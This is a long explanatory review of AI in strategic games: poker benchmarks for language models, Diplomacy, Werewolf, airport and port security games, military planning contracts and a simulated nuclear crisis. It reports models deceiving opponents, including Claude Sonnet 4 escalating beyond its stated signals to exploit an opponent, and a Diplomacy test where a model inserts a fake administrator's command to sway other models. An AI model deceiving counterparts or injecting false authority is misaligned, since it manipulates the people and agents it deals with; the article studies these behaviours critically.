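People disagree about how many real problems meet that condition. In Ars Technica, Jacek Krywko wrote that negotiations, financial markets and military conflicts usually lack fixed rules and clear winners. In the same article, the developers answered that work on any real problem starts with a simplified model of it. MIT News quotes their answer in *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI—until now*.

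A strategy that is excellent in a model may fail where the model is wrong, as happened to the poker programs that Lisý and Bowling tested. For Ataraxos, the model was almost identical to the real game. Its simulator followed the rules of Stratego, except that it declared a draw after 100 moves without a battle instead of 200, which improved training.

The rules of Stratego also fix which 40 pieces each side has, so every piece Ataraxos identified narrowed down the rest. An army may not know how many units its enemy has, or whether the enemy has a weapon it has never seen. Stratego has only two players, their interests are exactly opposed, and the rules determine the result of every game. In war or business, third parties may join in, and both sides may prefer a settlement to a fight.

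The same methods also work in games with partners. Sokota and colleagues used them to set new records in Hanabi and beat the best earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. But in both games the program's partners were copies of itself, so these results don't show that it could cooperate with people. Other programs have also reached a superhuman level in hidden-information games. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) report in *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* that Obscuro did so in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. Hidden information alone is therefore no longer a good reason to expect people to stay ahead, at least where a program can practise in an exact copy of the game.

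Ataraxos's ability to infer hidden facts from behaviour is the part most likely to be useful elsewhere. Analysts in many fields have to guess what a rival has or intends from its actions, and a list of plausible explanations with probabilities could help them even if a person made the final decision. Sampling a few dozen possibilities is also practical when there are too many to list.

Ataraxos learned to guess its opponent's hidden pieces because the simulator gave it the right answer in every position. Outside games, the truth about a rival's plans may come out years later or never, and analysts may have only a handful of past cases to learn from. The method seems most promising where investigators regularly discover the truth afterwards, as in some cases of fraud or computer intrusion. Even there, the examples would mostly be cases that somebody caught, and a rival who learned how the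 system worked could change its behaviour to mislead it. Simulating the missing examples would require a good model of the rival's behaviour, which is much of what the analyst is trying to find out.

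## General language models at poker, Diplomacy and Werewolf

Researchers designed Pluribus, Cicero and Ataraxos for one game each. General language models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, can attempt any game described to them in text. This is closer to what a real conflict would demand, since nobody can train a program on a particular war in advance. There is no public sign that the developers trained these models specifically for poker or Diplomacy, but their training text includes a great deal about poker. Li, Wang and Huang (2026) point out in *PokerSkill* that it includes strategy books, expert commentary and forum discussions.

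In the spring of 2026, the best language models still clearly lost to a strong poker program, but by much less than earlier models did. In games of negotiation and deception, researchers have mostly tested models against other models, which is weak evidence of how they would do against people.

### Poker against a fixed opponent

GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training tools, has a program that plays close to a Nash equilibrium. It learned by self-play and calculates its strategy during play. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models each play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against it. They call the program superhuman, and their main evidence is a 2022 match in which it beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. They put a strong professional's usual win rate at around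 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

Before each decision, the model received a written record of the hand and had to choose an action and explain it. It could not use a calculator or other tools. Both players began every hand with 200 big blinds, and the results include the same kind of correction for luck that Pluribus's makers used. Li, Wang and Huang later tested two newer models against the same program.

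| Player | Published | Result (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2026 | −136.2 |
| Always folds, or checks if it can't fold | March 2026 | −64.6 |
| Grok 4 | March 2026 | −60.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | −30.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | −20.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | −17.8 |
| GPT-5.3 | March 2026 | −16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | −17.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | −13.2 |

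GPT-4 would have lost less than half as much by folding every hand. OpenAI's models went from GPT-4's score to GPT-5.3's −16 in two years and nine months. The order of the models near the bottom of the table is uncertain, because the margins of error are 2.5 or more. The margins are also in some doubt. Provost and colleagues give a margin of 8.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, while Li, Wang and Huang report the same score with a margin of 4.4.

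GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 both lost less to this program than Slumbot had. This doesn't show that they would beat Slumbot, because Slumbot trained on a limited set of bet sizes and may be unusually vulnerable to an opponent that can bet any amount.

The models are also hard to compare with professionals, because Provost and colleagues tested no people. A loss of 16 bb/100 can't be compared directly with the 5 bb/100 a professional usually wins, because professionals win at that rate against other people. DeepStack beat the professionals it faced by 49 bb/100, but it is a different program and its opponents played for small prizes, so its result doesn't show that the models are better than professionals.

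### Misread cards and predictable bets

Some of the models' losses come from misreading their own cards. GPT-5.3 did so in about 2% of hands, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit, or the reverse. The mistake tended to happen at the start of a hand and then affect every later decision. Other models made worse errors. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 held a four and a seven with two more fours on the table, but wrote that it had a king and a queen and no pair.

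The models are also predictable. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An observant opponent could therefore fold most hands whenever GPT-5.3 raised again, so it would win little with its best cards. Provost and colleagues found that the models choose how to play the hand they hold without calculating how they would play the other hands they could have. Pluribus does calculate this before every decision.

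The benchmark can't measure how much the models would lose through this predictability, because GTO Wizard's program never adjusts to its opponents. Models lose to it by making moves that are bad in themselves, but not by making sound moves too often or too rarely. They would therefore probably score worse than the table shows against an expert who had studied their play.

Provost and colleagues judge the models "likely highly exploitable" from charts of which hands they play. Lisý and Bowling's test, which uncovered enormous weaknesses in programs that had looked closely matched, could measure how exploitable the models are. But the test requires a strategy's action for every pair of cards it might hold, so an experimenter would have to give a language model the same situation more than a thousand times, once for each pair.

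### What a rule book adds

Language models can explain poker theory well, yet they play poorly. Li, Wang and Huang think the difficulty lies in choosing which principle should decide a particular hand. The shared cards may favour a bet, the price of calling may favour a fold, and the opponent's earlier bets may suggest something else. A model that can explain all three considerations can still act on the wrong one.

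To test this idea, they wrote an ordinary program to do part of the analysis. It reads the cards, sorts the hand into one of 23 classes and recognises about 60 patterns of betting. It also keeps a budget for how much betting the hand justifies. For example, the best pair on the table is typically worth betting in two rounds and defending in all three, while a player with a middling pair should give up after one or two. The program then gives the language model the relevant advice and a short list of reasonable actions, and the model picks one.

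| Player | Without the rules (bb/100) | With the rules (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |
| No language model | – | −13.2 |

In the last row, the program took the first action on its own list, and it did exactly as well as GPT-5.5 unaided. GPT-5.5 with the rules was clearly better than the rules alone, so its judgement helped. The two Claude models also scored better than the rules alone, but by margins that could be due to chance.

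This is a large improvement without further training of the models, but it isn't evidence of general skill. Some of the researchers are experienced high-stakes players who wrote the rules after years of studying equilibrium strategies. Their program also reads the cards for the model, so part of the gain probably came from preventing misreadings. The paper's full title describes the result as expert-level poker, but that claim rests on a comparison with Slumbot, not with people.

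### Why winning a tournament is different

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, run Game Arena, where AI models play one another. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced a tournament in two-player no-limit hold'em for the top eight models on Game Arena's poker leaderboard. Such a tournament shows which of the eight did best against the others, but not how well any of them plays, since one has to win even if all eight are poor.

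A tournament can also reward a bad strategy. If most entrants in a rock-paper-scissors tournament favour rock, a program that always plays paper will finish first, even though anyone who notices this can beat it every time. OpenAI's o3 won a five-day no-limit hold'em tournament of nine chatbots, but most of the nine had trouble with bluffing, position and basic maths, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*.

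With more players at the table, results depend heavily on who wins the most from the weakest players. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) describes a test in which 17 models played 20,000 hands at tables of ten. Llama 4 Maverick entered many pots, seldom bet and often folded after putting money in, a style that loses money to the other players. GPT-5.2 came first with a rating of 1,132, on a scale where new models start at about 1,000.

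Luck is another problem. Each game lasted 100 hands, and the model that finished first in one seating went out early in another. GPT-5.1 ranked seven places below GPT-5, the model it replaced, which may reflect luck more than poker skill. Vals AI reduced the effect of luck by dealing the same cards again with the players in different seats. But ratings of this kind would stay the same if every model improved equally, whereas scores against an unchanging opponent would rise.

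### Diplomacy without special training

Cicero needed tens of thousands of human games to learn to negotiate. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets language models play full-press Diplomacy with no such training. The software describes the board in words, including the nearest enemy units and unclaimed supply centres, and lists every legal order. The models exchange private or public messages and then submit their orders.

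To compare models, the researchers had each one play France in 20 games. Copies of Devstral-Small, a model small enough to run on a home computer, played the other six countries. Each game ended by 1925 on the game's calendar. A model's score was the year it survived to plus its number of supply centres, with a bonus for each year remaining if it won outright.

Larger models generally scored higher. The scores had a correlation of 0.65 with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on which of two answers people prefer, so models that are better in general also tend to be better at this game. But between 6% and 14% of the orders were invalid, even though the models were given the legal ones.

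OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did best. Players usually come to dislike a country as its army grows, but o3, unlike Kimi-K2, stayed on good terms with its neighbours even when it was powerful. Duffy and colleagues wondered whether these friendships were holding o3 back by making it reluctant to take its allies' territory, so they reran the games without messages. In those games, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 rose from 0.65 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.79), to 3.1 points (p = 0.021).

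This result is interesting but weak. The claim depends on the difference between the two leads, which is about 2.5 points. Judging from the p-values, that difference has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the friendships may not have hurt o3 at all.

The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect. With the original prompt, the models often ordered their units to hold, which rarely wins territory. Mistral-Small, another small model, gave hold orders 58.9% of the time with that prompt and 24.1% after the researchers rewrote it to demand attacks. Devstral-Small, playing France, won three games out of ten with the original prompt and nine out of ten with the aggressive one. A low score may therefore mean that the prompt didn't make clear that the model should take risks, so results from a single prompt are weak evidence of what a model can do.

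### Persuading models and persuading people

Duffy and colleagues also tested persuasion. They set up a position from 1920 in which all six other countries regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve relations using one particular method. Mistral-Small played the other six. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy.

One method let Turkey insert a fake administrator's command into a message, ordering the recipient to obey. This changed recipients' attitudes about as often as the best honest or dishonest argument did, and the average change was more than twice as large. GPT-4.1-mini won recipients over only when it used the fake command. A person probably wouldn't be fooled by such a message, so these results are mainly evidence about how easily a small language model can be manipulated. They also measure what the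 recipients said about Turkey, which may differ from what they would have done on the board.

Games between people give a better idea of which tactics work on people. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label messages from webDiplomacy with eight tactics, including discussing moves, building rapport, reasoning, apologising and complimenting other players. It then checked whether players who used each tactic gained more supply centres that game year.

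All eight tactics correlated positively with gains in centres. Discussing specific moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24, followed by rapport at 0.20. Both are modest, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains. A statistical model that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres was right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

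Cause and effect are also unclear. Players who used one tactic a lot tended to use all of them, because they wrote more. Eventual winners negotiated more than losers throughout the game, even when the researchers compared players with the same number of centres. Negotiating may have helped them win, but keen players may both write more and play better, and a player with a promising position has more to discuss.

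When Li, Ng and colleagues gave language models situations from these games, the models used a different mix of tactics from people. Further training on human messages brought their mix closer to people's. But sounding more like a human player doesn't necessarily make a model as persuasive as one. Cicero learned from messages from the same website and was still less persuasive than people.

### Werewolf and the detection of lies

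In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest are villagers. The werewolves know one another and eliminate a villager each night. Each day, everyone talks and then votes to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win by finding the werewolves, so the game tests how well players lie and detect lies, and it requires very little other calculation.

Game Arena added Werewolf in early 2026, and on 22 January Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the first two places. Kelly reports that the two models could notice when a player's votes didn't match that player's public claims, and use this to win over their teammates. But he gives no figures for how often the models lied successfully or caught a liar. These can't be worked out from a ranking by results either, because a werewolf may survive by lying well or because the villagers reason badly, and when all the players are language models,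 there is no outside standard to tell which.

*WOLF*, another study of language models playing Werewolf, measures suspicion directly. The models' suspicion of the werewolves rose from about 52% to just over 60% over the rounds, while their suspicion of ordinary villagers and the doctor, a special villager, settled at around 45%. So the models learned something from longer conversations without becoming suspicious of everyone. But a gap of about 15 points leaves plenty of room for mistakes in a game where one wrong vote removes an innocent player.

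Kelly runs these experiments partly because they are a safe place to study deception. They don't show whether a model could fool an experienced human negotiator, or spot one who was lying. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' Diplomacy games, people were usually wrong when they marked Cicero's messages as lies, so a program wouldn't need to be very accurate to do better.

### When opponents break the rules

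The largest of these tests, a competition held for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, exposed a further problem with the rankings. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on 944 entries from 76 teams, which played 29,571 games. The entries included models with extra training and models surrounded by software for memory, planning or running code. They played four games:

- Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one.
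- A three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players talk and then privately choose whether to cooperate or betray the others.
- Codenames, in which one player gives a one-word clue to help a partner pick the right words on the board.
- Secret Mafia, a six-player game much like Werewolf.

Following the rules was a major obstacle. Many entries gave answers that the game could not accept, and the best ones repeatedly relied on added software to keep their play within the rules. In Secret Mafia, a small group of models made so many errors that the final ranking partly reflected who had survived other players' failures. If a villager drops out because of a badly formatted vote, the werewolves benefit without deceiving anyone.

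The organisers consider the rankings in Colonel Blotto and the Prisoner's Dilemma fairly trustworthy, but they have much less confidence in those for Secret Mafia. This is a problem because Secret Mafia was the game chosen to test sustained deception. The more a game depends on long conversation, the more chances a model has to fail for reasons unrelated to strategy.

*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* offers a partial remedy. It separately estimates how reliably a model avoids timeouts and invalid moves and how often it wins the games that end properly. The data cover 57 models, 30 games and about 38,000 matches, some of them with human players. Both estimates matter when judging a possible strategist. Even a brilliant general would be unreliable if one order in ten went to a unit that doesn't exist, although software that checks the orders could fix that fault more easily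 than it could fix bad strategy.

### What has carried over from the game programs

Noam Brown, who helped build Pluribus and Cicero, later worked at OpenAI on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. This resembles how the game programs search through possible moves before choosing one. The language models that do best at poker are all reasoning models.

More reasoning effort doesn't always help, however. Provost and colleagues ran GPT-5.3 at two levels of effort. It lost 18.2 bb/100 at the lower level, in a run that cost $288, and 16.0 bb/100 at the higher level, in a run that cost $1,041. The higher level cost about 3.6 times as much, and the improvement was well within the margin of error. By contrast, search made AlphaGo Zero far stronger.

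One likely reason is that a game program searches with an exact simulator, while a language model has to keep track of the game in its own words. If its first sentence gives the wrong suit, the rest of its reasoning is about a hand it doesn't have. Another reason is that language models mostly reason about the one hand they hold, which doesn't work well when cards are hidden.

GPT-5.4 averaged nearly eight minutes per hand, and its 5,000 hands cost $1,915, about 13 times the estimated cost of computing Pluribus's blueprint strategy.

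A language model can also hand the calculation to a program that does it accurately. Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players*, first trained a model to copy good play and then rewarded it for good individual decisions. Its explanations sounded more professional, but its play remained inaccurate. They got much better results by letting the model consult a solver, a program that computes equilibrium strategies, and then explain the solver's choice.

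Language models can also train by self-play, at least in text games. The software behind the NeurIPS competition has the exact simulator and scoring rule that such training requires. Equilibrium theory would apply to Colonel Blotto, which has two players with opposed interests. Self-play is riskier in Codenames, because copies of one model could settle on associations that no human partner would guess. A language model would at least start from human language, as Diplodocus started from human games, and penalizing drift from human language might keep the clues understandable.

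A model that plays a game badly may still write a program that plays it well. In Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues' *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, language models wrote poker programs and improved them over five rounds, and the programs then played in a six-player tournament. Claude 4 Sonnet's entries did best, but they played only against programs by other models, so their real strength is unknown. However, the methods behind Pluribus are public and need little computing power by today's standards. The GTO Wizard tests, which ban tools, therefore don't measure much of what a language model could achieve at poker. Such a ban would matter less in Diplomacy, because a program written from the rules alone would have the same trouble as DORA predicting what people will do.

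## Airport patrols and defence planning: game theory with payoffs written by experts

Police were using game theory against real opponents almost ten years before Libratus beat professional poker players. In August 2007, officers at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to decide where to set up vehicle checkpoints, and the US Coast Guard later adopted a similar program, PROTECT, for its patrols. Like the poker programs, both calculate how to act against an opponent who may know their strategy. But no rule defines how bad a terrorist attack is, so the developers had to get the payoffs from experts.

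### Committing to a random schedule

In a security game, a defender with too few patrols to cover every target chooses the probability of guarding each one. An attacker watches long enough to learn these probabilities, but cannot predict where the patrols will be on a given day, and then picks a target. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it.

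Suppose an airport has two gates and one patrol. An attack on an unguarded gate does 10 units of damage at gate A and 4 at gate B, while an attack on a guarded gate fails and does no damage. If the patrol always guards A, the attacker goes to B and does 4 units of damage. If the patrol tosses a fair coin each day to choose a gate, the attacker goes to A and succeeds half the time, so the average damage is 5, more than if it always guarded A.

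The best schedule makes the gates equally attractive to the attacker. If the patrol guards A with probability p, the defender loses 10(1 − p) on average from an attack on A and 4p from an attack on B. These losses are equal when p = 10/14, or about 71%, and the expected loss is then about 2.9 whichever gate the attacker chooses.

This is a zero-sum game, so the attacker gains nothing from knowing the equilibrium schedule. In other games, the defender can even benefit from committing first. Pita, Jain and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

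| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader does better with A whatever the follower does. The follower therefore plays C, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to choosing between A and B by a coin toss, C is worth an average of 0.5 to the follower and D is worth 1, so the follower plays D and the leader averages 3.5.

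### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

The airport police have too few checkpoints to cover every road and too few dogs to cover every terminal. Before ARMOR, a checkpoint that was active one day was inactive the next, so anyone who watched for a few days could have predicted which checkpoints would be active.

ARMOR's developers, most of them at the University of Southern California, described the problem as a set of payoffs. Each combination of checkpoints, road an attacker might use and type of attacker has one payoff for the police and another for the attacker. The payoffs depend on the damage an attack would do, the attacker's abilities and the chance that a checkpoint would catch them, which is lower in heavy traffic. The game isn't zero-sum, because even an attacker who is caught may value the publicity. According to Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009), the airport police's experts provided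 the security information.

The police don't know which type of attacker they face, so ARMOR gives each type a probability, which might be 20% for a well-financed terrorist and 80% for an amateur. The largest game had four types of attacker and 784 ways to assign the dogs. Each attacker could attack one of seven terminals or none. ARMOR could solve this game exactly in less than 80 seconds, so it didn't need the approximations that Pluribus relied on.

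Officers can overrule ARMOR by requiring or forbidding a checkpoint, for instance when they have a tip about a particular road. The program warns them if the change conflicts strongly with its calculations. If they overruled it often, the schedule would no longer be the best one even by the program's own payoffs.

In simulations, ARMOR scored higher than a schedule that gave every option the same probability. Three dog teams assigned by ARMOR even scored higher than six assigned uniformly at random. But with equal resources, ARMOR could not have scored lower, because the researchers scored both schedules with the payoffs ARMOR had used to choose the best schedule. The simulations therefore show how much ARMOR's schedule gains if the payoffs are right, but they don't test the payoffs themselves.

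The evidence from the airport itself is weaker. The police were pleased with ARMOR, which also saved them the work of writing schedules. They made several arrests at checkpoints it had scheduled, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car. Pita and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled experiment, so the old schedule might have caught the same people.

### PROTECT and the Coast Guard

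The Coast Guard has used PROTECT to schedule its patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) explain in *PROTECT* that a contracted company of risk analysts assigned a value to each target in the port, based on economic damage, injuries and deaths. The researchers modelled the game as zero-sum for simplicity, since working out how an attacker's values differ from the defender's would have required more information from experts.

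A patrol is a route through some of the port's nine patrol areas, with a choice of activity in each. Longer activities have a better chance of stopping an attack but leave less time for other areas. Suppose stopping an attack on a target is worth 150 and failing to stop it is worth −50. An activity that works half the time then has an expected value of 50 when the attacker chooses that target.

ARMOR assumes that attackers always pick the target that is best for them, but PROTECT allows for attackers making mistakes. It uses the quantal response model, in which the probability of attacking a target is proportional to exp(λ × the target's expected value to the attacker). This λ works in the opposite direction from the one in piKL. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ rises the attacker picks the best target more reliably. If one of two targets is worth one point more than the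 other, the attacker picks it 62% of the time at λ = 0.5, 82% at λ = 1.5 and 98% at λ = 4.

Nobody had data on how well terrorists choose targets, which the model represents with the parameter λ. Coast Guard experts suggested considering a broad range of values, and the researchers settled on 0.5 to 4. They chose λ = 1.5 because the resulting schedule did best on average across that range. In simulations where crews failed to carry out patrols as planned, it also held up better than a schedule designed for a perfectly rational attacker.

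Unlike ARMOR's developers, An and colleagues published a record of patrols before and after the switch to PROTECT. Before, patrols peaked on one day of the week and were scarce on another, and the crews did not consistently visit the most valuable targets more often. Afterwards, the quiet day disappeared and the valuable areas got more visits throughout the week. This is good evidence that PROTECT made the patrols less predictable and directed them to the targets that the analysts rated highly.

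It is harder to show that the port became safer. A Coast Guard team that plays the part of terrorists judged the patrols a better deterrent than before. Crews also reported more illicit activity, whereas there were no documented reports before PROTECT. The Coast Guard added no boats or staff, yet companies in the port remarked that "the Coast Guard seems to be everywhere, all the time". But during the same period the crews received better patrol instructions, and people told what to look for will probably report more. Terrorist attacks on ports are also so rare that a few years without one would be likely under any schedule.

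Some officers doubted that the schedule was random, because no patrol in a 60-day test started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. But if 60 patrols each start at a random hour, about two of the 24 hours will go unused on average. The researchers had to write a briefing on probability to explain this. People expect random choices to be more even than they are, which is one reason to let a computer make them in both port security and poker.

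The Coast Guard considered the Boston program a success and extended it to New York in 2012 and later to Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*. Researchers built similar programs to assign air marshals to international flights and to allocate security staff at airports. Their spread shows that security agencies found them useful, but not how many attacks they prevented.

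### What a wrong payoff costs

In the example with two gates, the best schedule guarded gate A 10 days out of 14. Suppose the experts were wrong, and an attack on gate B would really cause a loss of 8 instead of 4. An attacker who knows this goes to B, finds it unguarded 10 times out of 14 and causes an average loss of 5.7. With the right number, the defender would have guarded A with probability 10/18 and lost 4.4 on average. Choosing a gate by coin toss would have limited the average loss to 5, which is also less than with the calculated schedule.

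The solver found the exact answer to the problem it was given, but the value entered for gate B was wrong, so a faster computer or a better algorithm would not have helped. The defender might not notice the error, because the program would keep predicting a loss of 2.9 until there had been enough attacks to prove it wrong. A poker program with a similar flaw would lose chips, and its developers would eventually notice.

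Rough payoffs can still be useful. In this example, the calculated schedule beats the coin toss unless the true cost at gate B is more than 7, which is 75% above the experts' estimate. An and colleagues acknowledge that their payoffs may be inaccurate, and they ran simulations that added random errors to them. Pita and colleagues varied the probability of each of two attacker types between 10% and 90% and found that ARMOR's schedule barely changed.

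Neither test covers a target that the experts left out. The program would treat such a target as worthless, so patrols would cover it only by chance. Lisý and Bowling could expose the flaws in simplified versions of poker because they had the full rules to compare them with, but nobody has a complete list of the ways to attack a port.

### Strategy Robot and Strategic Machine

The technology behind Pluribus also has military customers. According to Carnegie Mellon University's 2019 announcement of Pluribus, Tuomas Sandholm has two companies with licences to the code: Strategy Robot, which works on defence and intelligence, and Strategic Machine, which covers poker, other games, business and medicine.

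In August 2018, Strategy Robot received a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes To Work for the Pentagon*. The contract supported the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon agency that works with technology companies.

The Air Force followed with a $2.7 million contract that ran from December 2020 to August 2022. The project summary in HigherGov's *FA864921C0006*, a page of contract records, argues that most military situations involve hidden information but that planners explore few of the strategies open to either side. It also says the company had been working on an Air Force planning problem for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff since November 2018. The new contract was meant to extend that work to more general problems.

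The total amount the company has received is unclear. Sweetspot's *STRATEGY ROBOT INC*, another summary of federal records, gives a total of $9.0 million from four awards, but its figures for the individual agencies add up to only $3.0 million. The one award it lists as active is for $500 from the Missile Defense Agency. Strategy Robot is also on the agency's *List of Scalable Homeland Innovative Enterprise Layered Defense (SHIELD) Contract Holders* (2026), with more than 2,400 other entries. Firms on this list may bid for work, but being listed isn't evidence that the agency uses the company's software.

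Much less is public about what the software does or how well it works. iHLS's *New Poker Partner for US Military* reports that Sandholm declined to discuss specific projects but said the software could handle simulations involving decisions such as where to place military units. The biography for a talk he gave in January 2025 mentions "multiple successful products for defense applications" but gives no results. Neither Strategy Robot nor Strategic Machine appears to have published a test of its products against human experts. Secrecy is normal in defence and doesn't suggest that the products failed, but it prevents outsiders from knowing whether methods that beat poker professionals also beat military planners.

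Results for some other military planning tools are public. Breaking Defense (2026) describes an Air Force test in which one AI tool produced plans that were "viable and tactically valid" 97% of the time. The tools worked from data that people had prepared, including the probability that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. A valid plan can also still lose if the enemy has a good answer to it. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, gave the Pentagon's Joint Staff a game-theory tool called SMACS after testing it on scenarios and threat data from experts. MITRE reports that the tool behaved stably, but stable answers could still be wrong if the threat data are wrong.

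In May 2026 the Pentagon invited companies to propose a planner much like the poker programs. The request, reproduced by G2Xchange, is for software that finds approximate equilibria in large zero-sum games with hidden information through self-play in detailed simulations. The most important test is defeating experienced red teams, who play the enemy in military exercises. Applicants also needed a working prototype and measured results against expert human teams, according to Sweetspot's *Game-Theoretic AI for Robust Course of Action (COA) Generation and Wargaming* (2026).

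Published results from such matches would be much better evidence than a list of contracts. They would show whether the software can outplay experts in a simulated war, where its designers have decided how often each missile hits and what counts as winning. A red team free to try things the designers hadn't thought of would be a harder test, but somebody would then have to judge what happened.

Another invitation, from the US Special Operations Command, is for software to coordinate at least 200 drones. Sweetspot's *Replanning for Evasive Autonomy to Counter Threats* (2026) lists "encoding Commander's Intent into a formal utility function" among the requirements, which means the contractor must turn what a commander wants into a formula that scores every outcome. If that formula puts too low a value on keeping drones for the next day, the software may sacrifice too many of them to reach the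 first day's target.

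## Crises, bargaining and shops: language models where no rule scores the play

Unlike the drone planner that the Special Operations Command wants, a language model can start with only a written description of the situation and no formula for scoring outcomes. Researchers have therefore had language models lead countries in simulated nuclear crises, bargain as buyers and sellers, and run vending machines. It is harder to judge how well the models did. A simulated nuclear crisis provides no feedback from the real world. Bargaining produces a price, but that price depends on how the other side thinks. A real shop provides daily feedback through the money it takes in.

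### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

Payne, who works at King's College London, based the two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has 1,944 nuclear warheads to the other's 347, but a much smaller army. The scenarios include a race for mineral deposits, a test of alliances and a suspected surprise attack.

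On each turn, a model first assesses the situation and predicts its opponent's next action. It then publicly signals what it intends to do and separately chooses what it will do. Both sides act at the same time, choosing from 30 options that range from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional attacks to an all-out nuclear strike on cities. Each option has a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models see only the descriptions. Payne counts an action as matching the signal if their numbers are within 50 points.

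| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

At the lower levels of the scale, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. Its actions went further than its signals 70% of the time in the middle of the scale and 60% of the time in the upper part. In one such case, Claude reasoned that its opponent probably expected restraint and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation", according to Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary for general readers.

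In a case like that, it seems fair to call the gap deception, as Payne does. The percentages are harder to interpret because the options are unevenly spaced on the scale. Most conventional options are about ten points apart, but the nuclear ones are 50 to 150 points apart. A model that announced limited sanctions and then launched limited air strikes would therefore count as having kept its word, while one that announced a nuclear test and then made a nuclear threat would not. Part of the change in Claude's behaviour may come from this spacing.

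It is also unclear what a false signal could achieve. Payne describes signals in one part of his appendix as a way to communicate within a turn, but says in another that neither side sees the other's signal until the next turn. If the second description is right, a false signal couldn't mislead the opponent about the move it accompanied, and could only affect the model's reputation later in the game.

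The evidence on escalation is clearer. In 95% of the games, at least one side chose a nuclear strike on a military target or a higher option, and 76% of the games reached the level of threatening to destroy cities. The 95% figure may slightly overstate how often nuclear weapons were used, because two of the higher options are threats, not strikes. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that made a concession, even when it was losing.

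Only one of the three all-out nuclear attacks was deliberate. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of the surprise-attack scenario. The other two came from a rule that simulates accidents. Each time a model takes a nuclear-level action, there is a 5% to 15% chance that the program escalates it by one to three steps, and in two games this turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. In the LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critic objects that Payne still describes GPT-5.2 at one point as willing to launch an all-out nuclear attack.

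GPT-5.2 played very differently when the game had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of the eight that had a deadline. It reached the level of a nuclear strike in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. But the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming briefings. One said that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. Another advised that, with the nation's survival at stake, "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario.

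### A formula that rewards escalation

Claude won eight of its 12 games against other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini four. These results depend on a formula that Payne wrote, much as the airport schedules depended on payoffs written by experts. On each turn, the side that chose the higher option gains territory in proportion to the gap between the choices. A side that gets five points ahead wins the game. Both sides lose forces in the fighting, but the rules, as Payne describes them, don't penalize the winner for dead civilians, lost allies or poisoned land.

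Under this formula, a side that keeps choosing lower options than its opponent loses ground, even if restraint would be wiser in a real crisis. GPT-5.2's losses in open-ended games therefore show only that it did badly by this measure, which it may not have been optimizing for. Payne assumes that a leader should seek the security of the state, with territory as a rough stand-in, but notes that this goal isn't explicit in the program.

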